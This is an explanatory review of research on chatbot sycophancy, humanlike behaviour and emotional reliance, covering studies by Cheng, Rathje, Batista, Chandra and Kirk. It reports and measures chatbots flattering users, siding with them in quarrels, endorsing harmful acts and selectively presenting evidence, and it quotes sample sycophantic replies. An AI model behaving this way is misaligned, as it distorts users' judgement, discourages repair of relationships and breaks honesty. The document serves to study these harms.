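# Sycophancy, Humanlike Behaviour and Emotional Attachment in Everyday Chatbot Use

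## Everyday chatbot use and the terms used to study it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general-purpose assistants. People use them to look things up, write code and draft letters, and many also ask them about their health, work and relationships. A companion app, such as Replika, is a chatbot sold for ongoing friendship or romance. Psychologists, communication researchers and AI companies now study how personal conversations with these products affect users. Much of their work is about chatbots that agree too readily, users who treat a program as a social being, and emotional reliance that builds up over weeks.

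An invented but ordinary exchange shows all of this. A user tells a chatbot that a friend cancelled a weekend away the night before it began, and that the friend has gone silent since the user sent an angry message. The user asks who was right. The chatbot replies that the anger makes sense, that cancelling so late was inconsiderate, and that the user did well to speak up. It does not know why the friend cancelled, and it does not ask. The user thanks it, goes on to some older grievances, and feels calmer. A week later, after a bad day at work, the user opens the chat again.

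### The chatbot agrees

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users beyond what the facts or the merits warrant. It is factual when the agreement concerns a checkable claim. If the user had insisted that the train tickets were refundable, and the chatbot had dropped its correct objection after a second protest, that would have been factual sycophancy. Social sycophancy is affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, and the verdict on the quarrel may be an example. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy slightly differently, into agreement about information, judgements and feelings. The last two fall roughly under social sycophancy.

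Du and colleagues also distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, empathy and human flattery. A hallucination is an output not grounded in reality or the available data, whereas a sycophantic reply may be accurate but still slanted to please the user. Empathy involves understanding another person's situation, which can mean telling them something unwelcome. Human flatterers want something for themselves, such as career advancement, while a chatbot has no such aim. People also usually flatter each other where others can see and scoff, but a chatbot's flattery reaches the user alone, which matters a good deal to the debate.

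It is hard to judge whether a chatbot's agreement goes "beyond what the merits warrant". The friend may really have been inconsiderate, in which case the chatbot was right. Nobody can tell from the user's side of the story, so researchers need an indirect measure. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. By that standard, 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance contained sycophantic behaviour, as did 25% of those about relationships. Claude often sided outright against the absent party based only on the user's account. The classifier was itself a Claude model, and staff checked only a small subset of its verdicts by hand, so the gap between 9% and 25% is probably more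 reliable than either figure.

### The user responds to it as a social being

Anthropomorphism means that a person attributes human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or awareness, to something that is not human. Relationship-seeking behaviour is chatbot behaviour that invites a bond. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes under this term humour, expressions of personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Anthropomorphism and relationship-seeking behaviour can each occur without the other.

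People can thank a chatbot without believing that anyone is there to receive the thanks. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer even when they knew the praise was insincere. The same gap between belief and response appears in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center on 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or entertainment purposes. Of these, 43% agreed that AI "understands me as a person" and 36% that it cares about their well-being. Some may not have meant this literally. One respondent wrote that AI does not care at all, "though it is good at making me feel like it does."

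That respondent describes something close to feeling understood, the sense that a partner grasps and cares about one's thoughts and feelings. Psychologists call this perceived partner responsiveness. The word "perceived" matters because the feeling can be real whether or not the partner actually understands or cares.

### The user comes back

Emotional reliance is turning to a chatbot regularly for comfort, reassurance or mood regulation. The user in the example has done this only twice, but it would count as emotional reliance if it became a habit. Reliance in this sense is not a disorder, as people also rely on family, pets and long walks. Some researchers use "reliance" on its own more broadly. Kirk and colleagues' measure of it includes acting on a chatbot's advice and using information it supplied, which a person could do without any emotion.

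In psychology, attachment is a lasting bond in which a person seeks closeness to someone, turns to them for comfort when upset, uses them as a base for exploring and is distressed by separation. Many chatbot studies use a looser standard. Kirk and colleagues mainly measured attachment by how sad participants felt each week when their conversations ended, and also measured feeling understood, reliance and comfort with disclosing personal information. A participant could score fairly high on all of these after a month without having a bond that an attachment researcher would recognise. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey gives a rough idea of how strong attachment is in ordinary use. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of respondents said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all.

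Problematic use is use that a person cannot control, that crowds out other parts of life or that continues despite harm. Problematic use and attachment can each occur without the other. For example, someone may sit up half the night asking a chatbot about the same symptoms but feel no fondness for it. In an interview for *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Harvard Business School researcher Julian De Freitas said that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and can bring a sense of security. The danger, according to De Freitas, is that attachment exposes users to emotional harm when the company changes the product.

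Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to repeat it. The two usually occur together, but people can keep seeking an experience even as it pleases them less and less. A user's high rating for a single chatbot conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a month of such conversations will affect them.

### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to compute how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers first adjust the numbers until the model predicts well across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant, so they train it further on examples of good replies. They then use preference training to adjust the model towards replies that people, or models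 imitating people's ratings, score highly. The model produces two or more replies to the same message, a rater picks the best one, and the developer makes similar replies more probable. In a common version, the developer also fits a separate scoring model to the ratings. It gives each reply a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance of being preferred; if one is a point higher, its chance is about 73%. The developer then tunes the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

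That formula does not record why a rater preferred a reply. A preference for the kinder verdict on a quarrel is recorded in the same way as a preference for the more accurate one, which is the main reason many researchers suspect that preference training produces sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues add that training typically aims for approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the product for months. But preference training does not inherently favour sycophancy, and its effect depends heavily on what the graders reward. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of many invented scenarios and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles for the model's behaviour.

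### How common personal use is

The available figures run from 4% to 68%, and most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted.

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, and published the results in December 2025. A third (33%) said they had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, and products made for companionship for 5%. The respondents were about to start an experiment that involved talking to an AI for up to a month, so the sample may over-represent people who are already at ease with chatbots, even though it matched the census.

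The best-known American figure is 27%. It reached the public through a *Washington Post* story of 2 September 2026, and it often circulates as a share of all Americans, as it does in Boles. The survey behind it was Elon University's, and its base was adults who use the internet. Rainie and Husser (2026), in the methodology to *The Rise of AI Companions*, explain that the polling firm YouGov questioned an online panel between 18 and 22 May 2026, with *Post* journalists helping to write the questionnaire. People counted towards the 27% if they used chatbots at least occasionally and had, in the past six months, used AI for any one of seven purposes:

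- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- asking for advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing feelings or things on their mind
- roleplaying situations they might face
- romantic chat

This group includes anyone who had asked a chatbot for a limerick even once. Entertainment was the most common purpose, selected by 66% of the group, while 38% had sought personal advice, 32% had discussed their feelings and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Among all adult internet users, that is about 10% for personal advice, 9% for feelings and 5% for loneliness. These smaller figures are more relevant to the example of the quarrel than the size of the whole group.

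Anthropic's figure of 6% is a share of conversations rather than people. The company drew a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of that group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, so advice on relationships came to less than 1% of all the conversations. A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. If every user had the same 6% chance of seeking guidance in each conversation, someone who held twenty conversations in a year would have a 71% chance of doing so at least once. The true share is lower because some users ask constantly and others never do, but it must be well above 6%. Claude's users are also not a representative sample of the public.

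The numbers are higher among young people. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, which need not have been personal, and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault describes the 33% both as the share who "had an AI companion" and as the share who used AI as one. A teenager who occasionally vents to ChatGPT might say they have used AI as a companion but not that they have an AI companion. The 33% matches the British figure only by coincidence, since the two surveys asked different questions of different populations.

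Surveys disagree about how many people use chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, based on a May 2026 survey. A month later, the Pew Research Center put chatbot use at 49% of US adults, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Asking only about the past week should have produced the lower figure, but it produced the higher one. The gap is more likely due to differences in who answered and which products the questions brought to mind.

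For effects that build up over weeks, the British weekly figure of 8% is a better guide than the yearly totals to how many people are exposed. That is a minority of people in the UK, but still millions.

### Four views of what drives the effects

Researchers disagree about what matters in an exchange like the one about the cancelled weekend. Some think the chatbot's agreement does the harm, because it distorts users' judgement and makes them surer of their own side. Others emphasise humanlike behaviour, which they think creates attachment whether or not the chatbot agrees with the user. A third group takes a more favourable view, arguing that chatbots give real emotional support and that the calm the user felt was a benefit. A fourth thinks users' own needs explain most of the effect, because lonely or anxious people seek out chatbots and rely on them more, so the chatbot is blamed or credited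 for the effects of needs they already had.

These views can all be partly true, but they predict different things. They differ on whether a chatbot's agreement comes mainly from its training or from how users tell their stories, whether regular use makes people more or less lonely, and whether an agreeable chatbot makes friends and family look worse by comparison. They also differ on whether the rare cases in which users develop delusions are an extreme form of ordinary use or a separate phenomenon. If what users enjoy differs from what does them good, someone has to decide how agreeable and warm a chatbot should be.

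## The view that agreement distorts users' judgement

On this view, the chat calmed the user who complained about the cancelled weekend but left them worse off. The user was surer of having been in the right, knew no more about the friend than before, and was probably less inclined to apologise for the angry message. People who hold this view argue that this can happen even to users who are not lonely, gullible or unwell, because most adults give some weight to a favourable verdict from an adviser who seems neutral, and chatbots give favourable verdicts much more freely than people do.

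Most of the evidence about quarrels comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The paper covers how often chatbots take the user's side and includes three experiments on how this affects people.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven that anyone can download. They used GPT-4o to sort each model's replies, then calculated an action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirm what a user did, counting only those that clearly affirm it or clearly do not. Two trained students who sorted a sample by hand agreed with each other on 84% of the clear cases but could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality, so the rate leaves out implicit and neutral replies.

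The models first answered 3,027 requests for personal advice, nearly all from Reddit. Each request also had a reply written by a person. The human advisers affirmed the user's action in 39% of their clear replies. The models did so in 77% to 94% of theirs, with an average of 87%.

The researchers also took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. They picked only posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human reader explained that the park had no bins because visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

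The remaining 6,560 prompts were statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature or lying about having sent documents. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47% of their clear replies, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", must be a gap in percentage points. In an appendix to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list rates of 87% for the models and 39% for humans, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore affirmed users' actions about 2.2 times as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents the figure as a ratio, describing a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's point of view. This common reading understates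 the difference, because a 49% increase on the human rate would bring chatbots to only 58%.

The comparison also depends on whether implicit and neutral replies are counted. These made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions and 68% of the human ones. With them included, people clearly affirmed the user in 12% of replies and clearly disapproved in 19%. The models affirmed the user in 11% to 40%, and two of them, Mistral-7B and Qwen, no longer stand out from people. On these questions, chatbots differ from human advisers most consistently in how rarely they disapprove. No model did so in more than about 7% of its replies, and most did so in only 2% or 3%.

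### What agreement did to people in a quarrel

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four family disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, the narrator announces a six-week pregnancy at Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier. Each participant read a single reply that either cleared the narrator or, like Reddit readers, blamed the narrator. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

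In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling off a party list or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The chatbot had one of two sets of hidden instructions. One version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite. Both were polite and empathic, and neither was to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it. When the researchers fed the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the agreeing version's than to the other's, which makes the agreeing version a fair stand-in for the products people were using at the time.

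| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling right, out of 7 | Fall in willingness to make amends, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

Each figure compares people who got an agreeing reply or chatbot with people who got a disagreeing one. The differences in points are more informative than the percentages, because a scale that starts at 1 has no true zero, so "62% more right" has no clear meaning. The effects were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people already have a firm opinion of a quarrel they were part of. A full point on a seven-point scale is still a large change for a conversation of eight rounds.

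Among participants who had read a disagreeing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letter to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. This was an exploratory analysis, and nobody sent the letters. Participants were also asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to pick a side. Even so, the difference shows that the chatbot's verdict influenced what people would say to someone else.

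The participants were American adults, in their thirties on average, and most probably had no special vulnerability. The effects barely changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for age, gender, personality, experience with AI and attitudes towards it. People who liked AI were more easily swayed in one of the experiments with imagined disputes, but there was no reliable sign of this in the live chat. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary users are susceptible, but it does not show that everyone is equally so, because the researchers did not measure loneliness or mental illness.

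### A colder tone and an AI label did not help

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's friendly tone affects users' judgement. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the manner of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", and participants read either this version or a neutral one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, which suggests that a more businesslike chatbot might do just as much damage. Participants read only one short message about an imagined dispute, so the experiment does not show what effect weeks of humanlike behaviour might have.

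In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had, though an AI wrote every reply. Participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less, thought its quality was lower and were less inclined to return for more advice. Yet the agreeing reply swayed their judgement about as much as it swayed the other participants' judgement.

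This suggests that a notice reading "written by AI" will not do much to protect users. They learn from it that an AI wrote the advice, but not that the AI usually sides with whoever is asking. The experiment had about 200 people in each of its four groups, so it could have missed a small protective effect but would probably have detected a large one.

### Why people believe a chatbot that agrees

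One explanation is that the agreeing chatbot seldom brings up the absent person's point of view. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the disagreeing one did so much more often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this keeps users focused on themselves, which earlier research has linked to less willingness to make amends. In the case of the cancelled weekend, the chatbot could have asked whether the friend had fallen ill or run out of money. The explanation is plausible but untested. A chatbot told to defend the user will naturally say less for the other side, and no participant talked to one that agreed with them while also taking the other person seriously.

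Another explanation is that users mistake agreement for objectivity. According to Stanford University (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language instead. For example, when one user asked whether it had been wrong to tell a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they were not, the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

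The experiments give this explanation some support. After the live chats, 7% of people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot volunteered that it was objective or unbiased, even though they had heard only their own side. The figure was 8% for the disagreeing chatbot. Few people mentioned the subject at all. In the experiment on labels, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. However, the researchers did not control how objective the adviser seemed, so participants may also have judged it objective because they liked its verdict.

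People also fail to recognise sycophancy when they discuss politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the reverse effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. They preferred the sycophantic one and chose it when they could. It also made them more likely to rate themselves above average for qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

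Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts, which usually occur together in sycophantic replies. They found that people enjoyed the conversation because the chatbot validated them, but that their attitudes hardened because of its one-sided choice of facts. If that holds generally, removing every compliment from a chatbot's replies could still leave most of the distortion in place.

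### What a chatbot's approval is worth

A careful reasoner can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the user in the quarrel has no idea who was right and starts at 50%. Suppose the chatbot affirms 51% of users who are in the wrong, as in the Reddit test, and 90% of users who are in the right. The 90% is an assumption, because Cheng and colleagues report no such rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that a user who receives approval is in the right:

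(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.51) ≈ 0.64

The chatbot affirms 51% of people who are in the wrong, so its approval justifies raising a user's confidence of being in the right from 50% to 64%. A user who believes the figure is only 10% will arrive at 90%. Both calculations are sound, so the extra 26 percentage points come entirely from the user's mistaken belief about how often the chatbot affirms people in the wrong.

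On the same assumptions, criticism is more informative than praise. If the chatbot objects, the probability that the user was right falls from 50% to 17%. Asking for a second opinion in a new chat can make the user more overconfident. A user who still trusts the 10% figure and treats two approvals as independent evidence will go from 90% to almost 99% confidence, although the second reply is based on the same one-sided story and adds very little evidence.

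A chatbot that approves of everyone gives the user no information, so the correct estimate stays at 50%. Some models come close to this. *When the market asks no price*, an article on the psychology of chatbot use, cites results from ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, in which language models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. In those cases, the friend who cancelled could have received the same reassurance as the user.

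Batista and Griffiths (2026) present a fuller model of this kind in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user weighing several hypotheses tells the chatbot one of them, chosen at random in proportion to how probable the user currently thinks each one is. An impartial chatbot replies with an example drawn from the real world, whereas a sycophantic one replies with an example that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true. The user takes the sycophantic chatbot's example for impartial evidence.

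Batista and Griffiths prove that users learn nothing from this on average. Across many users, the examples occur in exactly the proportions that users would expect from their existing beliefs, so they give no reason to change those beliefs. But an individual user who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis becomes steadily more confident in it, whether or not it is true. This happens even without vanity or wishful thinking, as long as the user mistakenly assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

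They then tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In such puzzles, most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it out of 100 and received a new set of numbers that fitted the true rule. Some chatbots had instructions to choose numbers that also fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, others to choose numbers that broke it, such as 2, 8, 14, and others to present random even numbers from a list. One group used GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose.

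Only 6% of the people who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 30% of those who saw random even numbers. Yet the ordinary chatbot's users became 5 points more confident, while confidence in the random group fell by 57 points. Ordinary GPT-5.1 and the chatbot told to confirm the user's guess had statistically equivalent effects on discovery and confidence. Another group used a chatbot that was told to make them feel intelligent and correct but was given no instructions about which numbers to choose. About 12% of them found the rule, twice the share in the ordinary group, which fits with Rathje and colleagues' finding that selective evidence does more harm than flattery.

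The result has some weak points. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), and those who stayed may have been better at puzzles. When the chatbot deliberately tried to disprove people's guesses, only 14% found the rule, which was not significantly better than when it confirmed them. Number puzzles also lack the emotion of a quarrel. But they have a correct answer, so we can be certain that participants were growing more confident in wrong guesses.

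The pattern is similar for practical tasks with right answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that sycophantic language models misled novices who used them to solve problems, harming both their performance and their learning. Novices bring misconceptions to the task and may not know enough to notice when a chatbot agrees with one.

### Whether it helps to know

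One remedy, based on Bayes' rule, is to tell users how often chatbots agree with them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They aimed to explain delusional cases, but their model is just as relevant to ordinary use because the simulated user reasons perfectly and has no prior leaning. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, the chatbot picks a piece of evidence to mention, and the user updates their belief. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer.

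This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the risk but did not remove it, because it could still select which truths to mention. Warning the user also lowered the risk. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, even a user who knew exactly how such replies worked, and was unsure only how common they were, did worse than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the pattern became easy to spot and the user stopped trusting the chatbot, so a moderately sycophantic chatbot can mislead an informed user more than an extremely sycophantic one.

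The simulated user learns about the question only from the chatbot, which is an important limitation because a real person can ring the friend, ask someone else or find out later what happened. Real people are also less disciplined than the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies, including *Invisible Saboteurs*, in which some people became more sceptical once they noticed a chatbot's sycophancy, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

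### Objections

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University challenged Cheng and colleagues in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect but questions the comparison with humans. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect everyday life, where people are also likely to be sycophantic to each other. Strangers on Reddit can be blunt because they owe the poster nothing, while a close friend might have said much the same as the chatbot.

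In their response, Cheng and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that no single human baseline suits every use because people treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as external and neutral, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They call it "an open question" whether friends and relatives would agree more or less than chatbots do.

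Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots are unusually sycophantic more than the claim that sycophancy changes minds, because the experiments compared two kinds of reply and did not depend on how friends behave. The objection does matter for judging how much harm chatbots add, since a chatbot changes little if the user would otherwise have heard the same verdict from a loyal friend. But people generally know that a loyal friend is biased and can allow for it, and the friend may know the other person or have to live with the consequences of bad advice.

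A more serious problem is that the live chats had no correct answer. The researchers sought ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, and nobody independently judged who had been at fault. Some participants who felt more in the right may have been right, and some who offered to apologise may have done so only because a chatbot had called their behaviour morally unacceptable. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism. It shows that chatbots can change how people judge their own quarrels. The firmer evidence that they make people's judgement less accurate comes from the number puzzle. The imagined disputes also support this, if one trusts Reddit's verdicts.

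Another limitation is that all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments measured what people felt and intended just after reading a reply or finishing a chat. Researchers can learn whether such changes build up only from longer studies, such as the three-week one in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones, so the exact endorsement rates are probably out of date. However, Anthropic still found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's relationship conversations in 2026.

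Meng also warns in the letter that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and less usable. Participants did rate the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to the agreeing chatbot. In their response, Cheng and colleagues cite the experiment on tone as evidence that warmth was not what distorted people's judgement, so a chatbot could in principle deliver an unwelcome verdict kindly. But the kinder wording did not significantly improve participants' ratings of the replies or their willingness to return. They seem to have liked the agreeing verdict itself, so a gentle manner may do little to make up for an unwelcome one.

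## The view that humanlike behaviour creates attachment

The chatbot in the quarrel took the user's side and sounded as though it cared, and a week later the user came back. Researchers who emphasise humanlike behaviour think people come back because of this caring manner. In their view, people respond to warmth, humour and signs of personal interest in much the same way whether these come from a person or a program. A chatbot that offers them every day could therefore create a bond even if it judged every quarrel fairly.

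### Where the idea comes from

In January 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum published a description of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. It might answer a sentence beginning "I am" with a question beginning "How long have you been". SmarterArticles' *Real Grief for Simulated Friends* (2026) recounts that colleagues who knew how ELIZA worked began confiding in it, and that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. If the story is typical, very crude cues will get people to open up to a chatbot even when they know how it works. But it is only an anecdote, and the secretary may have wanted privacy, as people do when writing in a diary, without feeling anything for the program.

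Ten years before ELIZA, the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote about radio and television hosts who talk to their audience as if to a friend. Regular viewers come to feel that they know the host well, while the host does not know they exist. Horton and Wohl called this bond parasocial. They thought such bonds were a normal addition to social life and worried only about people whose social life they replaced. Applied to chatbots, their theory predicts that affection will grow with repeated contact and that users will be upset when the contact ends. A chatbot also answers each user individually, which a television host cannot do, so the effect might well be stronger.

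In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University studied how people treat ordinary computers. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when they gave the ratings on that same computer than when they gave them on paper or at another machine. Nass concluded that people apply social rules to machines automatically, without believing that the machine has feelings. This predicts that users will be polite to a chatbot from the first exchange, but not that politeness will turn into affection.

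Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that anthropomorphism has three causes. People know more about humans than about anything else, so something that talks like a person brings that knowledge to mind. They also want to explain and predict events, and often find it convenient to suppose that an unpredictable thing has intentions. Finally, they want company, and those who lack it are quicker to find it in pets or machines. A chatbot should therefore seem more human if it talks like one, if its behaviour is hard to predict, or if the user is lonely. The prediction about loneliness concerns the user more than the chatbot, and is central to the view that users' own needs explain most of the effect.

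Some evidence suggests that people look for intentions behind puzzling behaviour. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot that followed conversational strategies the participants did not know about. When Day kept asking how something had made them feel, it seemed more intentional to them, and one participant said that it "has a mind of its own". When the researchers revealed the strategies at the end, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. The disenchanted participants differ from Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew how ELIZA worked and wanted to talk to it anyway. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can illustrate the theory but not test it.

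Surveys have a different weakness, which is that they can find associations without showing what causes them. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need*, gave 473 undergraduates a questionnaire about the AI tool they used most. Students who saw the tool as more humanlike tended to like it more, those who liked it more felt more emotional support from it, and those who felt more supported reported a stronger need to belong. Tian and colleagues treat these associations as a chain that starts with humanlike perceptions, whereas Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo would start it with the need for company. The answers fit either order because they were collected on a single occasion. Researchers have to vary humanlike behaviour themselves to find out what it causes.

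### How a steering vector sets the dose

In the most thorough experiment on the question so far, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make a chatbot warmer or colder. They didn't use plain-language instructions because these are imprecise, and users can talk a chatbot out of following them.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer while it is running:

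h′ = h + λv

Here *h* is the model's list, *v* is the steering vector, and the multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add. At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1, they add the whole vector and the model becomes strongly relationship-seeking. At λ = −1, they subtract it and the model becomes cold and formal. For values in between, they add or subtract part of the vector.

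To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that invited a bond with one that avoided it. They adjusted only *v*, leaving the model unchanged, until adding *v* made the inviting replies more probable and subtracting it made the avoiding ones more probable. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download. The method needs such a model because outsiders cannot alter the internal numbers of a closed product such as ChatGPT.

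The researchers then checked that changing λ had the intended effect. In a preliminary study, 297 people chatted with the model at different settings. Their ratings of how sociable, warm and humanlike it was rose steadily with λ, while the model remained about equally coherent. The researchers also simulated conversations in which users demanded a change of style, for example by asking the model to talk like a close friend. The steered model's score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

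The same scale roughly shows where commercial chatbots stand. An automatic grader scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and scores rose by about one point a year. The median model from 2025 matched a multiplier of about 0.27, so it was somewhat warmer than unsteered Llama.

### The two trials

Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with census-matched samples of UK adults. In the main trial, 1,996 of the 2,028 people they had surveyed about using AI for company had at least one conversation with a model. The trial scheduled five to ten minutes of conversation every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of them reached the end. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

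Both trials randomly assigned participants to one of five doses (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each dose in the main trial. They also randomly assigned half the participants to choose from a menu of personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half to discuss UK policy. Separately, they randomly assigned half the participants to a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them, while the rest started afresh each time.

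The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions within each trial, so differences between doses, topics and memory conditions are very probably effects of those conditions. They did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between a month of conversations and a single session are weaker evidence.

The table shows the main differences between warm models (positive multipliers) and cold ones (negative multipliers) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

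| What participants rated | Warm models compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How likeable the model was | +7.4 points |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
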